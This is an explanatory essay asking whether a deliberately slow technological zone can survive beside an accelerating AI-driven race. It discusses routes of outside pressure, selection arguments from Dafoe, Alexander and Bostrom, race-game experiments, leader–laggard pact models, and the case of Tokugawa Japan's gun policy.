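# Can a slower zone of technology be kept apart from an accelerating race?

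## What a slow zone is and how outside pressure reaches it

A slow zone is a territory, community, market or technical system that deliberately keeps its technology fixed or slow to change. Examples include a religious community that refuses cars and a hospital that keeps the same scanner software for fifteen years because its staff trust it. A region too poor to buy tractors is not a slow zone, because nobody there chose to go without them. A slow zone can still use modern technology. A stock exchange full of computers qualifies if its operators keep one thing, such as the speed of trading, at a pace they choose.

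The fast side is whatever lies outside the zone and develops faster. It is often in a race, where each party speeds up because it fears falling behind the others. The boundary is the rule, barrier or distance that separates the zone from the fast side, together with anyone who enforces it. An ocean can separate the two without enforcement until better ships make it easier to cross. Where there is an enforcer, it may be inside the zone, such as a council of elders, or outside it, such as a government that grants the zone an exemption.

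Some people hope that part of the world could keep a slower, predictable technology while the rest races ahead. Whether this is possible depends on what crosses the boundary and on what kind of technology the fast side is developing.

### Technologies that settle and technologies that speed themselves up

Stewart Brand, an American writer, co-founded the Long Now Foundation to encourage long-term thinking. In a 2000 essay for *Time*, which the foundation republishes, he contrasted technologies that settle down with those he called self-accelerating. The telephone, the car, television and jet travel each accelerated for a while, changed society and then settled down. At some point, keeping them the same became more profitable than transforming them, a condition Brand called "lock-in". He thought computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology were different because their products are used directly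 to make the next generation. For example, engineers use new chips to design more powerful ones.

Suppose a village refuses the telephone. The pressure on the village grows while its neighbours connect their houses, then levels off, so a village that has coped for ten years with fully connected neighbours has probably seen the worst. If the outside technology feeds its own development, the pressure on a slow zone does not level off, and having coped last year is weaker evidence that the zone will cope next year.

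Brand expected a middle course in which different technologies move at different rates. He granted that a free society finds it hard to slow down, because if one country gave up the next technological revolution, "another country would gladly take it up". But he also listed forces that could slow acceleration: ageing populations tired of keeping up, a market for novelty that might dry up, and religious and political resistance. The new technologies, he wrote, "may be self-accelerating, but they are not self-determining". His forecast has held up unevenly. Nanobots that build better nanobots are still hypothetical, while computing has become more self-accelerating.

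The question is urgent in late 2026 because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that research at the AI company Anthropic was moving about twice as fast in October as a year earlier. The estimate ranges from a 30% speed-up to a tripling, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*. It is hard for outsiders to check, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Meanwhile, demand from AI data centres has helped push the price of some memory chips up tenfold in a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, and a household with no interest in AI now pays 33% more for an Xbox.

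Several proposed remedies would slow the fast side itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build it first. This is Brand's point about the other country with more at stake. A slow zone is meant to stay out of the race without slowing it, so the boundary has to hold even if nobody outside shows restraint.

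### Five routes of pressure

A route of pressure is a way the fast side changes conditions inside the slow zone. The five routes are supply, shared hardware, economic competition, the spread of capabilities, and force. Only force requires anyone on the fast side to want something from the zone, or even to know it exists.

Supply is the plainest route. A joiner can keep a thirty-year-old saw running only as long as he can buy belts for it. If the manufacturer stops making the belt because its other customers have all moved to a newer model, he must replace the saw or stop work, even though he has kept his own rules and nobody has attacked him. Sellers can also turn to better customers. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, the memory maker Micron gave up selling directly to consumers to put its resources into AI. A stockpile closes this route while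 it lasts. Making the part within the zone closes it for longer, provided the zone can also make the tools and materials the part requires.

Shared hardware causes problems even for people who don't need to buy anything. An old corded telephone works in a power cut because it draws its power from the copper line. When the telephone company replaces the copper with fibre for its broadband customers, the telephone stops working in power cuts. Its owner shared the line with people who wanted something else from it, and the company designed for them. A zone that is self-sufficient in finished goods can still share manufacturing capacity with the race. Engadget notes that the high-bandwidth memory AI developers need competes with ordinary computer memory for the same capacity to process wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips.

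Economic competition puts pressure on a slow zone through prices and wages. A baker who kneads by hand charges four pounds for a loaf, and a factory begins to sell a similar one for half that. She loses customers, and either closes or buys a machine. Economic competition can also lead the zone's members to leave or break its rules. A young man leaves because the wage outside is double, and a farmer whose community forbids tractors quietly hires one because it saves him a week's labour. Both cases count here as economic competition because the men were drawn by the economic benefits of faster technology. Such decisions affect more than the people who make them, because a zone can lose its people or its rule through a series of individually sensible choices. According to one well-known argument, economic competition alone lets faster development overrun slower development, though this argument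 has drawn serious replies.

Capabilities spread when something only a few could do becomes cheap and available to many. A bicycle lock that only a skilled thief can open gives much less protection once a shop sells a ten-pound tool that opens it, even though the lock has not changed. Something similar may be happening to encryption. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that in December 2026, after recent advances in the field, US security agencies and a group of technology companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz was still waiting for the situation to become clearer, so the size of the danger is uncertain. But an organisation that has changed nothing may be less safe than it was. Following its own rules more strictly does not help, because the change is in what other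 people can do. It can update its defences, but to that extent it is no longer slow.

The last way outside pressure reaches a slow zone is through force. For example, a larger port might send armed trawlers into the waters of a fishing village that keeps to sail and hand nets, and leave them there. A credible threat achieves the same result with less effort. To be safe from force, a zone needs arms, a protector, or the luck to have nothing a stronger neighbour wants. If it relies on arms, it may have to keep pace in weapons to stay slow in everything else.

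The routes also reinforce one another. When spare parts for the old saw become expensive, the new saw becomes more economical, and a supply problem turns into economic competition. People in the zone who watch only one route can therefore misjudge where the danger lies.

### Has lasted, would last, must last

Someone who calls a slow zone stable may mean any of three things:

- *The record:* the zone has lasted, between two dates, under the pressures it actually met.
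- *The forecast:* the zone would last under some stated pressure stronger than any it has met so far.
- *The guarantee:* the zone will last whatever the fast side does.

"Guaranteed stable" is not an established term. It is simply a description of the strongest of these claims.

A route is open if nothing at the boundary limits how much pressure can come along it. The guarantee covers any amount of pressure that could come along any route, even if the fast side never applies it. A single open route therefore makes the guarantee false, because the fast side could, now or later, use that route to apply more pressure than the zone can bear.

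The record is still true despite this argument, since a village that has stood without walls for two hundred years has still done so. The forecast can also be true, so long as the pressure it mentions comes by some other route or stays below the level that would break the zone. For example, a monastery with a year's grain stored can truthfully say that it would outlast a doubling of the price of bread, even though a small army could end it in an afternoon.

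A slow zone's long survival does not guarantee that it will last. If a zone has a constant 1% chance of collapse each year, its chance of lasting two centuries is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A two-hundred-year record is therefore compatible with that risk, yet such a zone has only about a 37% chance of lasting another hundred years. This calculation favors survival in two ways. It assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful if outside technology is self-accelerating, as Brand describes. It also ignores selection, since the zones that come to mind are the ones that lasted long enough for somebody to write about them.

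The guarantee is too strict a standard for most purposes. No state, bank or marriage would meet it, and a slow zone that falls short of it may still be well worth having. The standard matters when someone offers a slow zone as the only protection against an irreversible outcome, because a good record so far is then weak reassurance. For most other purposes, the claim to argue about is the forecast, which means little until its defender specifies which pressure the zone will withstand, along which route, and for how long.

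### Keeping a way of life and keeping bargaining power

"Lasting" can also mean two things. A zone keeps its way of life if its members go on living and working by the rules they chose. It keeps its bargaining power if it can still make the fast side take account of its wishes, for example because it sells something the fast side needs or has votes, weapons or knowledge that matter outside the zone. A zone can lose its bargaining power and keep its way of life. Its members still farm, pray or trade as they always did, but they now depend on a stronger party's permission. The reverse also happens when a zone arms or modernises to keep its influence and gives up the way of life that the influence was meant to protect.

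The loss of bargaining power can be hard to notice from inside a slow zone, since daily life need not change, but the boundary comes to depend on other people's goodwill. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand imagined an extreme version in which some people ride each new wave of technology out of sight while others lag behind, still feeling its pull "but no longer able to see it". Those left behind would struggle to negotiate because they could not tell what to ask for.

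Brand also offers a more hopeful picture. The Long Now Foundation's *Pace Layers framework* sets out his idea that a civilisation has fast parts, which respond to shocks, and slow parts, which hold memory and steady the whole. As he put it in a passage quoted in *Traction Heroes Ep 39: Pace Layers* (2026), "Fast gets all our attention, slow has all the power." If he is right, fast and slow parts can coexist for a very long time. But his slow layers belong to the same system as the fast ones and constrain them, as law constrains commerce. A slow zone that has withdrawn from the fast side does not constrain it. The idea therefore suggests that slow and fast can coexist where the slow part has kept some hold over the fast one, but it gives less reason for hope about a zone that has only its way of life left.

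How quickly a slower party loses bargaining power depends on where it starts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI developers trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by thirteen to fourteen if they could not follow closely behind and learn from American models and methods. It concludes that the United States could limit its developers' compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and lose much of its lead but not all of it. These are one analyst's estimates of a slowdown that has not happened. They also concern a leader that slows down a little, whereas a community that fixed its technology generations ago has no lead to lose.

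### What to ask of each case

Asking the same questions about every zone helps us compare zones as different as a country and a piece of software. What did the zone hold fixed? This is often narrower than the zone's reputation suggests, and a zone that fixes one thing and lets the rest change differs from one that fixes everything. Which routes of pressure were open? Who enforced the boundary, and did the enforcer depend on the fast side? Who lost money, freedom or lives because of the boundary, and how much did they lose? What ended the zone, or what sustains it now? If the zone still exists, we also have to ask whether the fast side has ever had a strong reason to put pressure on it.

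The cases are Tokugawa Japan, the Amish in North America, stock exchanges that slow down trading, long-lived equipment affected by the memory chip shortage, old software exposed to AI that finds its flaws, the European Union's rules on AI, and two proposals for a world with advanced AI. One proposal would confine fast development, and the other would set aside a reserve for humans beside a machine economy.

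## The argument that faster development overruns slower, and the replies

If a well-known argument about selection is right, no slow zone can last for ever beside a fast side, however loyal its members are to its rules. The argument works like natural selection, so it does not depend on anyone being greedy or hostile. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A new technology gives wealth or military strength to whoever adopts it, and at least one group adopts it.
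2. Every group, including the slow one, depends on things that others can take from it or outbid it for, such as land, energy, customers and young people.
3. The adopters' advantage keeps growing for as long as they develop faster.
4. Nobody has the power to hold all the groups back.
5. Sooner or later, therefore, the slow group must adopt the technology or lose what it depends on.

How much the argument matters depends on how long "sooner or later" is. People planning a zone to last sixty years can accept the whole argument and still go ahead if they have reason to think the pressure will take a century to become unbearable. Anyone who wants a guarantee that the zone will last has to find a false premise in the argument.

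### Armies and markets

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the argument a scholarly form in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He was trying to settle a dispute among scholars of technology. In the 1960s to 1980s, some wrote as if technology had a will of its own and humans had little control over it. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied inventions in detail and found only people making choices, with many dead ends on the way to the modern bicycle or aeroplane. Dafoe noticed that scholars who studied the details tended to find choice, while those who looked at whole centuries tended to find necessity. He thought both were partly right, because people do choose, but over a long period competition removes some of the choices.

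In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that technology only opens a door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He described selection at several levels. A person working alone can build what she likes, but to spread it she needs money and must compete economically. A community whose way of life pays for itself may still be conquered by a neighbour, and one that survives its neighbours may exhaust its environment. Even when war is rare, it can shape this process, because rulers who fear it copy their neighbours' technology in advance. Dafoe compared them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than learn from a crash.

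This makes his theory hard to test. If a country builds steelworks because its leaders fear invasion, Dafoe counts that as an effect of competition, but a critic can reply that the leaders built them because they believed in military greatness. Dafoe admits this difficulty, so he looks for cases where people resisted the pressure for a long time and then gave in when faced with a visible threat. His main case is Tokugawa Japan.

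Dafoe also takes a British example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local control. Dafoe dates the switch to a national grid to the Second World War, when the local system had become too expensive, but Parliament set up a board to build the grid in 1926, so much of the change came in peacetime. The example is better evidence that cost can make a country give up an established system than that war can.

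Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, so a rich country with friendly neighbours has more choices than his theory would have allowed it in 1700. He thinks, though, that fear of falling behind an adversary still moves domestic politics. Bertram offers a weaker version of the theory in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, claiming only that more advanced technology raises the chance that a state or culture will survive. On that version, slow zones are at a disadvantage, but some get lucky. *When will a Darwinian Approach be Useful for the Study of Society* (2017) accepts that some Darwinian claim about society is quite likely true, but denies that social scientists should change how they work because of it. Similarly, even if selection acts on societies, we cannot tell from that whether a particular zone will fall in ten years or in a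 thousand.

Better weapons may also matter less than expected. Drawing on the military historian Trevor Dupuy's analysis, the Dupuy Institute suggests that people will probably keep offsetting deadlier weapons with new ways of fighting, so that battles continue to cause heavy losses without a decisive result. This is more reassuring for a zone whose weapons are slightly out of date than for one whose neighbour can outspend it a hundred times over. A difference in growth rates can produce a gap of that size within a generation.

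### Getting richer and losing ground

Suppose a slow zone starts with 20% of world output and grows 2% a year, a respectable rate for a rich country today. The rest of the world grows 25% a year, which no large economy has ever kept up for long, although some people expect such rates from advanced AI. If world output starts at 100, it develops like this:

| Year | Zone's output | Output of the rest | Zone's share |
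|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 5 | 22 | 244 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 24 | 745 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 30 | 6,939 | 0.4% |

If the zone's economy grows 2% a year and the rest of the world's grows 25%, then after twenty years the zone is about 1.5 times as rich as it was at the start, and the rest of the world is about 87 times as rich. The zone's output relative to everyone else's halves roughly every three and a half years, even though nobody has taken anything from it.

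For many purposes the lost share does no harm. A family that owns its house and grows its own food eats as well as before, whatever its neighbours earn, and the Amish have never needed a large share of North America's output. The zone may even gain, since rich neighbours can pay more for its cheese and sell it medicines it could not make.

The share matters when both sides want the same scarce thing. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on a good in fixed supply, such as seaside land or power from an existing dam, buyers from the zone get 20% of it at the start and 0.4% twenty years later, even though they are 50% richer by then. Chips are similar for a few years at a time, because new factories take that long to build. It helps if the zone already owns the scarce good. Its members can refuse to sell their land at any price, but each of them could get rich by selling and leaving,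 and the temptation grows every year.

The share also matters if the fast side can turn output into force. At the start, 1% of the fast side's output equals 4% of the zone's. After twenty years, it equals more than twice everything the zone produces. A military budget that put little burden on the fast side's taxpayers would then exceed the zone's entire output.

Poorer countries have often caught up with richer ones by copying them, but a slow zone has decided not to copy, so the gap in growth could last. It may also widen. Suppose an economy's output Y grows according to the rule dY/dt = aY^(1+b), with constants a and b. If b is zero, growth is exponential, and an economy that starts twice as large as another stays twice as large. If b is above zero, the larger economy also grows by a higher percentage each year, and a small lead turns into a huge one. In *Could one country outgrow the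 rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, considers such accelerating growth as a way that a country with advanced AI might come to produce nearly everything without conquering anyone. The same reasoning lies behind the fear that a machine economy would outgrow its human neighbours. It assumes that growth keeps accelerating and that the leader can stop others from copying its methods.

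### Which technologies take the market

Technologies improve at very different rates, which figures for a whole economy don't show. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts 97% of US patents into 1,757 domains, which are groups of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. Researchers have good measurements of performance over time for only about thirty domains. For the others, Singh and colleagues inferred the rate of improvement from how central a domain's patents are in the patent citation network, the measure that had best matched the known rates. Their estimates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8% a year, for one kind of network management software. Most of the fastest domains are software, where direct measurements are rare, so the highest estimates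 are among the hardest to check.

Singh and colleagues treat performance as growing exponentially, Q(t) = Q₀e^(kt), where the rate k differs between domains but stays roughly constant within each. If that is right, a technology with a higher rate eventually overcomes any head start. For example, if a new technology starts with a tenth of the old one's performance but improves 30% a year while the old one improves 5%, it catches up in about eleven years.

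Guo, Park and Magee (2016) use this reasoning in *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* to claim that a domain which improves much faster than a competing one will "almost always eventually" dominate their markets. They infer this from the steadiness of the improvement rates and do not test it. Their own work was a three-month student project on sorting drug patents. The claim seems reasonable as an expectation, but not as a law.

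The argument also needs an exception for buyers who want something the faster technology does not offer. Quartz watches keep better time than mechanical ones and cost far less, yet people still buy mechanical watches because they admire the workmanship. A slow zone can support itself in the same way if outsiders value goods made by its slower methods, such as handmade furniture. Improvements in furniture factories would do it little harm, though a change of fashion could ruin it.

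### Technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace, co-founder of the forecasting project AI Impacts, doubts that somebody always adopts a valuable technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists many valuable technologies that people have resisted or restricted. By her account, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about half a million people a year worldwide. Countries might become more competitive by genetically altering their citizens, but hardly any have tried, and they didn't need a treaty to hold back. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

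Her examples are a good answer to the claim that economic value makes a technology unstoppable, but a weaker answer to the selection argument. Vaccines mainly benefit patients, and altering babies would take twenty years to make a country more competitive, so a government that refuses either is not soon at a disadvantage. The pressure to adopt is much stronger when a technology quickly gives a large benefit to whoever adopts it first, as a better weapon does. Grace also describes restraint by the fast side, which a slow zone cannot count on.

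Nuclear power comes closer to what a slow zone needs, since one country largely stopped building while others carried on. Builders in the United States started hardly any new reactors between the late 1970s and 2013, while the American economy more than doubled in size. The country could do without new reactors because its power companies had other ways to make electricity, mainly coal and gas. A zone with a good substitute can give up a technology with little loss. A technology that does many kinds of work at once, as advanced AI might, would be harder to replace.

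The nuclear halt also harmed people outside the nuclear industry, because more reactors would have meant less coal smoke, which damages lungs. Sectors depend on one another, so a partial slowdown can be riskier than it looks. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. A zone that stops between the two is left with the problem. For example, a hospital that connects its machines to a network and then freezes its security software is exposed to new attacks without the defences against them. Whoever decides what a zone will hold fixed therefore needs to know which technologies protect people from which others, and that is hard to know in advance.

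This worry counts against freezing all technology at a chosen date. It does not rule out partial slowdowns, and Buterin himself wants people to develop defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

### When nobody can call a halt

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explains why racers don't agree to stop even when racing does them so much damage. He describes a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so pollution wipes out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. Then one farmer switches off his filter and earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others notice and switch off theirs too, and profits fall back to zero, which no farmer wanted or could have prevented alone.

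Alexander applies the same thinking to a community that walls itself off from the world and bans dangerous research. As outside competition increases, it can lose, join the race, or spend more and more of its resources on the wall. How closely a slow zone's predicament resembles this depends on how much of its environment it shares with everyone else. A fish farmer with his own pond isn't harmed by other farmers' waste, although he may still lose customers to cheaper fish from the lake. A zone can also sustain a wall that costs 2% of its income in every generation, so Alexander's three options are as bleak as he suggests only if the cost keeps rising.

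The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a more radical version of the argument ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which minds can run as software and copy themselves. Some spend part of their time on music, friendship and play, while others only work and make more copies. If the second kind multiply faster, they end up with most of the world's resources without having to attack anyone, and the things that make life worthwhile gradually disappear, perhaps including consciousness.

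Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy, since any region that opted out could outgrow the rest. This led him to the idea of a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI, and it need not interfere in daily life. A singleton could hold everyone back, which the argument assumes nobody can do. It could also protect a slow zone very well by forbidding anyone to outcompete it beyond a certain point. But the zone would have hardly any bargaining power, and if the singleton changed its policy, nobody else could protect the zone.

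### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) gives some idea of how competitors behave without such an authority. The researchers recruited 471 people online and based their main analysis on 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players got 1 point each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. When one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

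The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time from the second round on. They did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The data supported neither of the two main preregistered predictions. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players who liked to gamble were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

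The finding in the title comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han devised after the experiment, and such analyses are more likely to pick up a fluke. Its clearest result was that players responded to their rivals. If a player had chosen Safe and was level with the rival, an Unsafe move by that rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80 to 90%. The effect of position was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one of the two fullest statistical models (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggested the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that players become reckless in response to a reckless rival than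 that they do so because they are behind.

The payoffs help to explain why players copied each other. With a maximum risk of 60%, someone who always played Safe against a rival who always played Unsafe could expect about 5 points in total, and could raise that to 27 by playing Unsafe too. If both had always played Safe, they could have expected 59 each. The game works like Alexander's lake example with only two farmers. A slow zone is in a different position from the players, who could not leave the race and were competing for the prize even when they played Safe.

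Another result is more encouraging for a zone that develops more slowly. In the researchers' analysis of the game at a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy was to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player using this strategy stayed half a step behind for good but avoided setbacks, which only winners could have. Outside the laboratory, however, the winner's accidents often hurt other people too.

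### A pact between leader and laggard

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a race in which accidents hurt both sides, and asked when the rivals could agree to avoid racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and a bargain in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy.

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, which build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings some immediate benefit and has a small chance of being the breakthrough to "transformative AI", which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Neither state knows how many discoveries away the breakthrough is.

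Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, the pact ends for good and both go back to racing. The leader gains because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both can expect fewer accidents.

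Stafford and Trager work through a high-stakes case in which the loser loses 4 per period, the winner gains 1, and research costs 1. The pact holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself because the laggard is not enough of a threat. If the loser's loss is reduced from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race. The two-discovery gap depends on the values they chose, and other values allow a wider range. More generally, when stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, a pact may need a laggard who is close enough to be a threat but not close enough to expect to win.

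When ordinary discoveries bring little immediate benefit, however, a large enough gap can always prevent a race. Either the laggard sees no point in competing and drops out without a deal, or the leader shares its knowledge to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

The leader can sometimes pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but in other cases this fails. The gap widens while the payments continue, until the laggard can no longer catch up and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing before then, the leader foresees that, and they never make the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing. Stafford and Trager also find that a sharing pact can in some cases survive even when one side cannot check whether the other is cheating.

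Their real-world case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only barred weapons from spreading. Countries without weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, and the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. This fits the model fairly well, since those countries were close enough to building a bomb to matter. But it is not a clean test, because some states had American protection as another reason to go without a bomb, at least one historian denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and there is evidence that civilian help makes states more likely to seek weapons.

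A slow zone that joined such a pact would be slow in only one technology, and others would keep arriving from outside. It would also have to remain able to restart the race, because that threat deters the leader from breaking the pact. A community that gave up research generations ago could not make this threat. It may be content to stay out anyway if the benefits of joining the race are small, but in the model the leader's breakthrough still harms the loser in every later period.

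## Tokugawa Japan, 1630s to 1850s

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1868. From the 1630s they let only a few foreigners trade and forbade their subjects to go abroad, and for about two centuries Japanese guns hardly changed. Unlike a religious community, which depends on the country around it to respect its boundary, Japan had its own government and soldiers to defend one.

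### From civil war to closed ports

In 1543 a ship carrying Portuguese traders took shelter from a storm at Tanegashima, an island off southern Japan. The island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, by the Japanese ministry MLIT. Some historians think traders and pirates had already brought similar guns from Southeast Asia. By 1545, smiths in several towns were making matchlocks.

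The lords of Japan were fighting a long civil war and had good reason to buy guns. The Date family sent 100 gunners and 100 spearmen to invade Korea in 1592. Eight years later it fielded 1,200 gunners, more than its spearmen and archers combined.

Tokugawa Ieyasu won the civil war in 1600, and he and his heirs then had to stop the other lords from starting another. In 1607 he made Nagahama the only town authorised to make guns and gunpowder. Its gunsmiths had to report sales to Edo, and the shogunate later paid them whether or not they made guns, so they would not look for other customers. The lords had to spend part of their time in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Travel and a second household also used up money they might have spent on soldiers.

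Foreign trade threatened this arrangement because it could make a distant lord rich and supply him with arms. The shoguns also doubted the loyalty of Japanese Christians. In a series of edicts between 1633 and 1639, they forbade Japanese people to leave the country, threatened to execute those who came back from abroad, and expelled the Portuguese. During those years peasants, many of them Christian, rebelled at Shimabara and Amakusa in the south-west. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) gives an estimate of 37,000 rebels and family members, most of whom died.

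The shogunate could enforce its edicts against Europeans too. When the Portuguese colony of Macau sent envoys in 1640 to ask to resume trade, officials executed 61 of the party. In 1647 two Portuguese warships came to Nagasaki. Tens of thousands of soldiers gathered there, and the ships left without a treaty.

From 1641 the Dutch were the only Europeans who could trade in Japan, and they had to live on Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. But the country was never fully closed. Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki, the lords of Tsushima traded with Korea, and the lords of Satsuma traded through the Ryukyu kingdom, now Okinawa. According to Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, so much silver left by these routes in the 17th century that the shogunate tried to reduce the flow. From 1720 the shogunate also admitted Western books that did not promote Christianity, and Japanese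 doctors and astronomers learned from them. The Dutch gave officials regular reports on world events. The shogunate therefore controlled who and what came in, but could still follow much of what happened outside.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the Tokugawa period famous among arms-control advocates. While serving in the Korean War, he learned that a Japanese army with guns had reached the Chinese border centuries earlier. According to a Nippon Foundation account, this did not fit his picture of samurai with swords, and he wondered why the Japanese had stopped using guns. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), he argued that they went back to the sword after 1637 and lived almost without guns for more than 200 years.

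Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The Nippon Foundation's account proposes it as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Perrin also thought it proved that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's point.

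Historians of Japan reject the story as well, because the Japanese kept their guns. Enomoto collects the evidence from Japanese scholars' archival research. In the Matsumoto domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687 and the warriors had 200. In part of the Kumamoto domain, village guns rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, when Perrin thought guns were disappearing. After the rebellion of 1637, the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back. One estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns.

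Villagers mostly used their guns to hunt, or to scare boar and deer away from crops. Warriors practised marksmanship as a martial art. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes how guns appeared more and more off the battlefield, such as in the shogun's New Year ceremonies.

The Japanese largely gave up shooting each other. An ordinance of 1610 made death the penalty for everyone in a village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither side would fire on the other. Protesters who brought guns to an uprising fired them as signals.

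Despite this criticism, Perrin is right that Japanese guns stopped improving. The Japanese knew by 1643 of the flintlock, which makes its own spark and needs no burning cord, but it never became common. Historians usually explain this by the long peace. No lord was losing battles because he lacked flintlocks, and old matchlocks were good enough for farmers to scare off boar. Regulation must have contributed too, since the gunsmiths of Sakai, another gunmaking centre, could not accept private orders until 1746. But Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, decades after the controls began, so the industry could still produce guns in quantity when customers wanted them, and customers wanted the existing design.

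Peace and regulation are hard to separate, because the same government imposed both. This version is still more useful than Perrin's to anyone planning a slow zone, because it doesn't require a whole people to give up a useful weapon out of love for the sword. The selection argument did not apply inside Japan, because the shogunate could hold all the competitors back, but it had no such power over anyone outside Japan.

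### Why nobody forced the ports open sooner

For a long time, few outsiders wanted much from Japan. English merchants closed their trading post in 1623, before the main edicts, because it lost money. A voyage from Europe took many months, and China and India offered larger markets on the way. Foreigners also had no easy way in, because the shogunate was so strong at home that no lord could safely invite them in as allies against it.

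Foreign interest in Japan grew in the 19th century. Whaling ships came to the northern Pacific and needed food and water. The United States acquired a Pacific coast, and its steamships would need coal on the way to China. In 1808 a British warship, the *Phaeton*, entered Nagasaki under a Dutch flag to look for Dutch ships to capture, and threatened the harbour until it got supplies. The magistrate of Nagasaki, who had been unable to stop it, killed himself. In 1825 the shogunate ordered its coastal defenders to fire on any Western ship that came near, and in 1837 they fired on an American merchant ship bringing shipwrecked Japanese sailors home.

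Then Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. Dutch and Chinese traders brought news of the war to Nagasaki while it was still under way. In August 1842 the shogunate withdrew its order to fire on foreign ships and told officials to give them food, water and fuel and send them away. Much as Dafoe would expect, Japan's rulers changed their policy because of what a fleet had done to a much larger neighbour, even though no fleet had attacked Japan.

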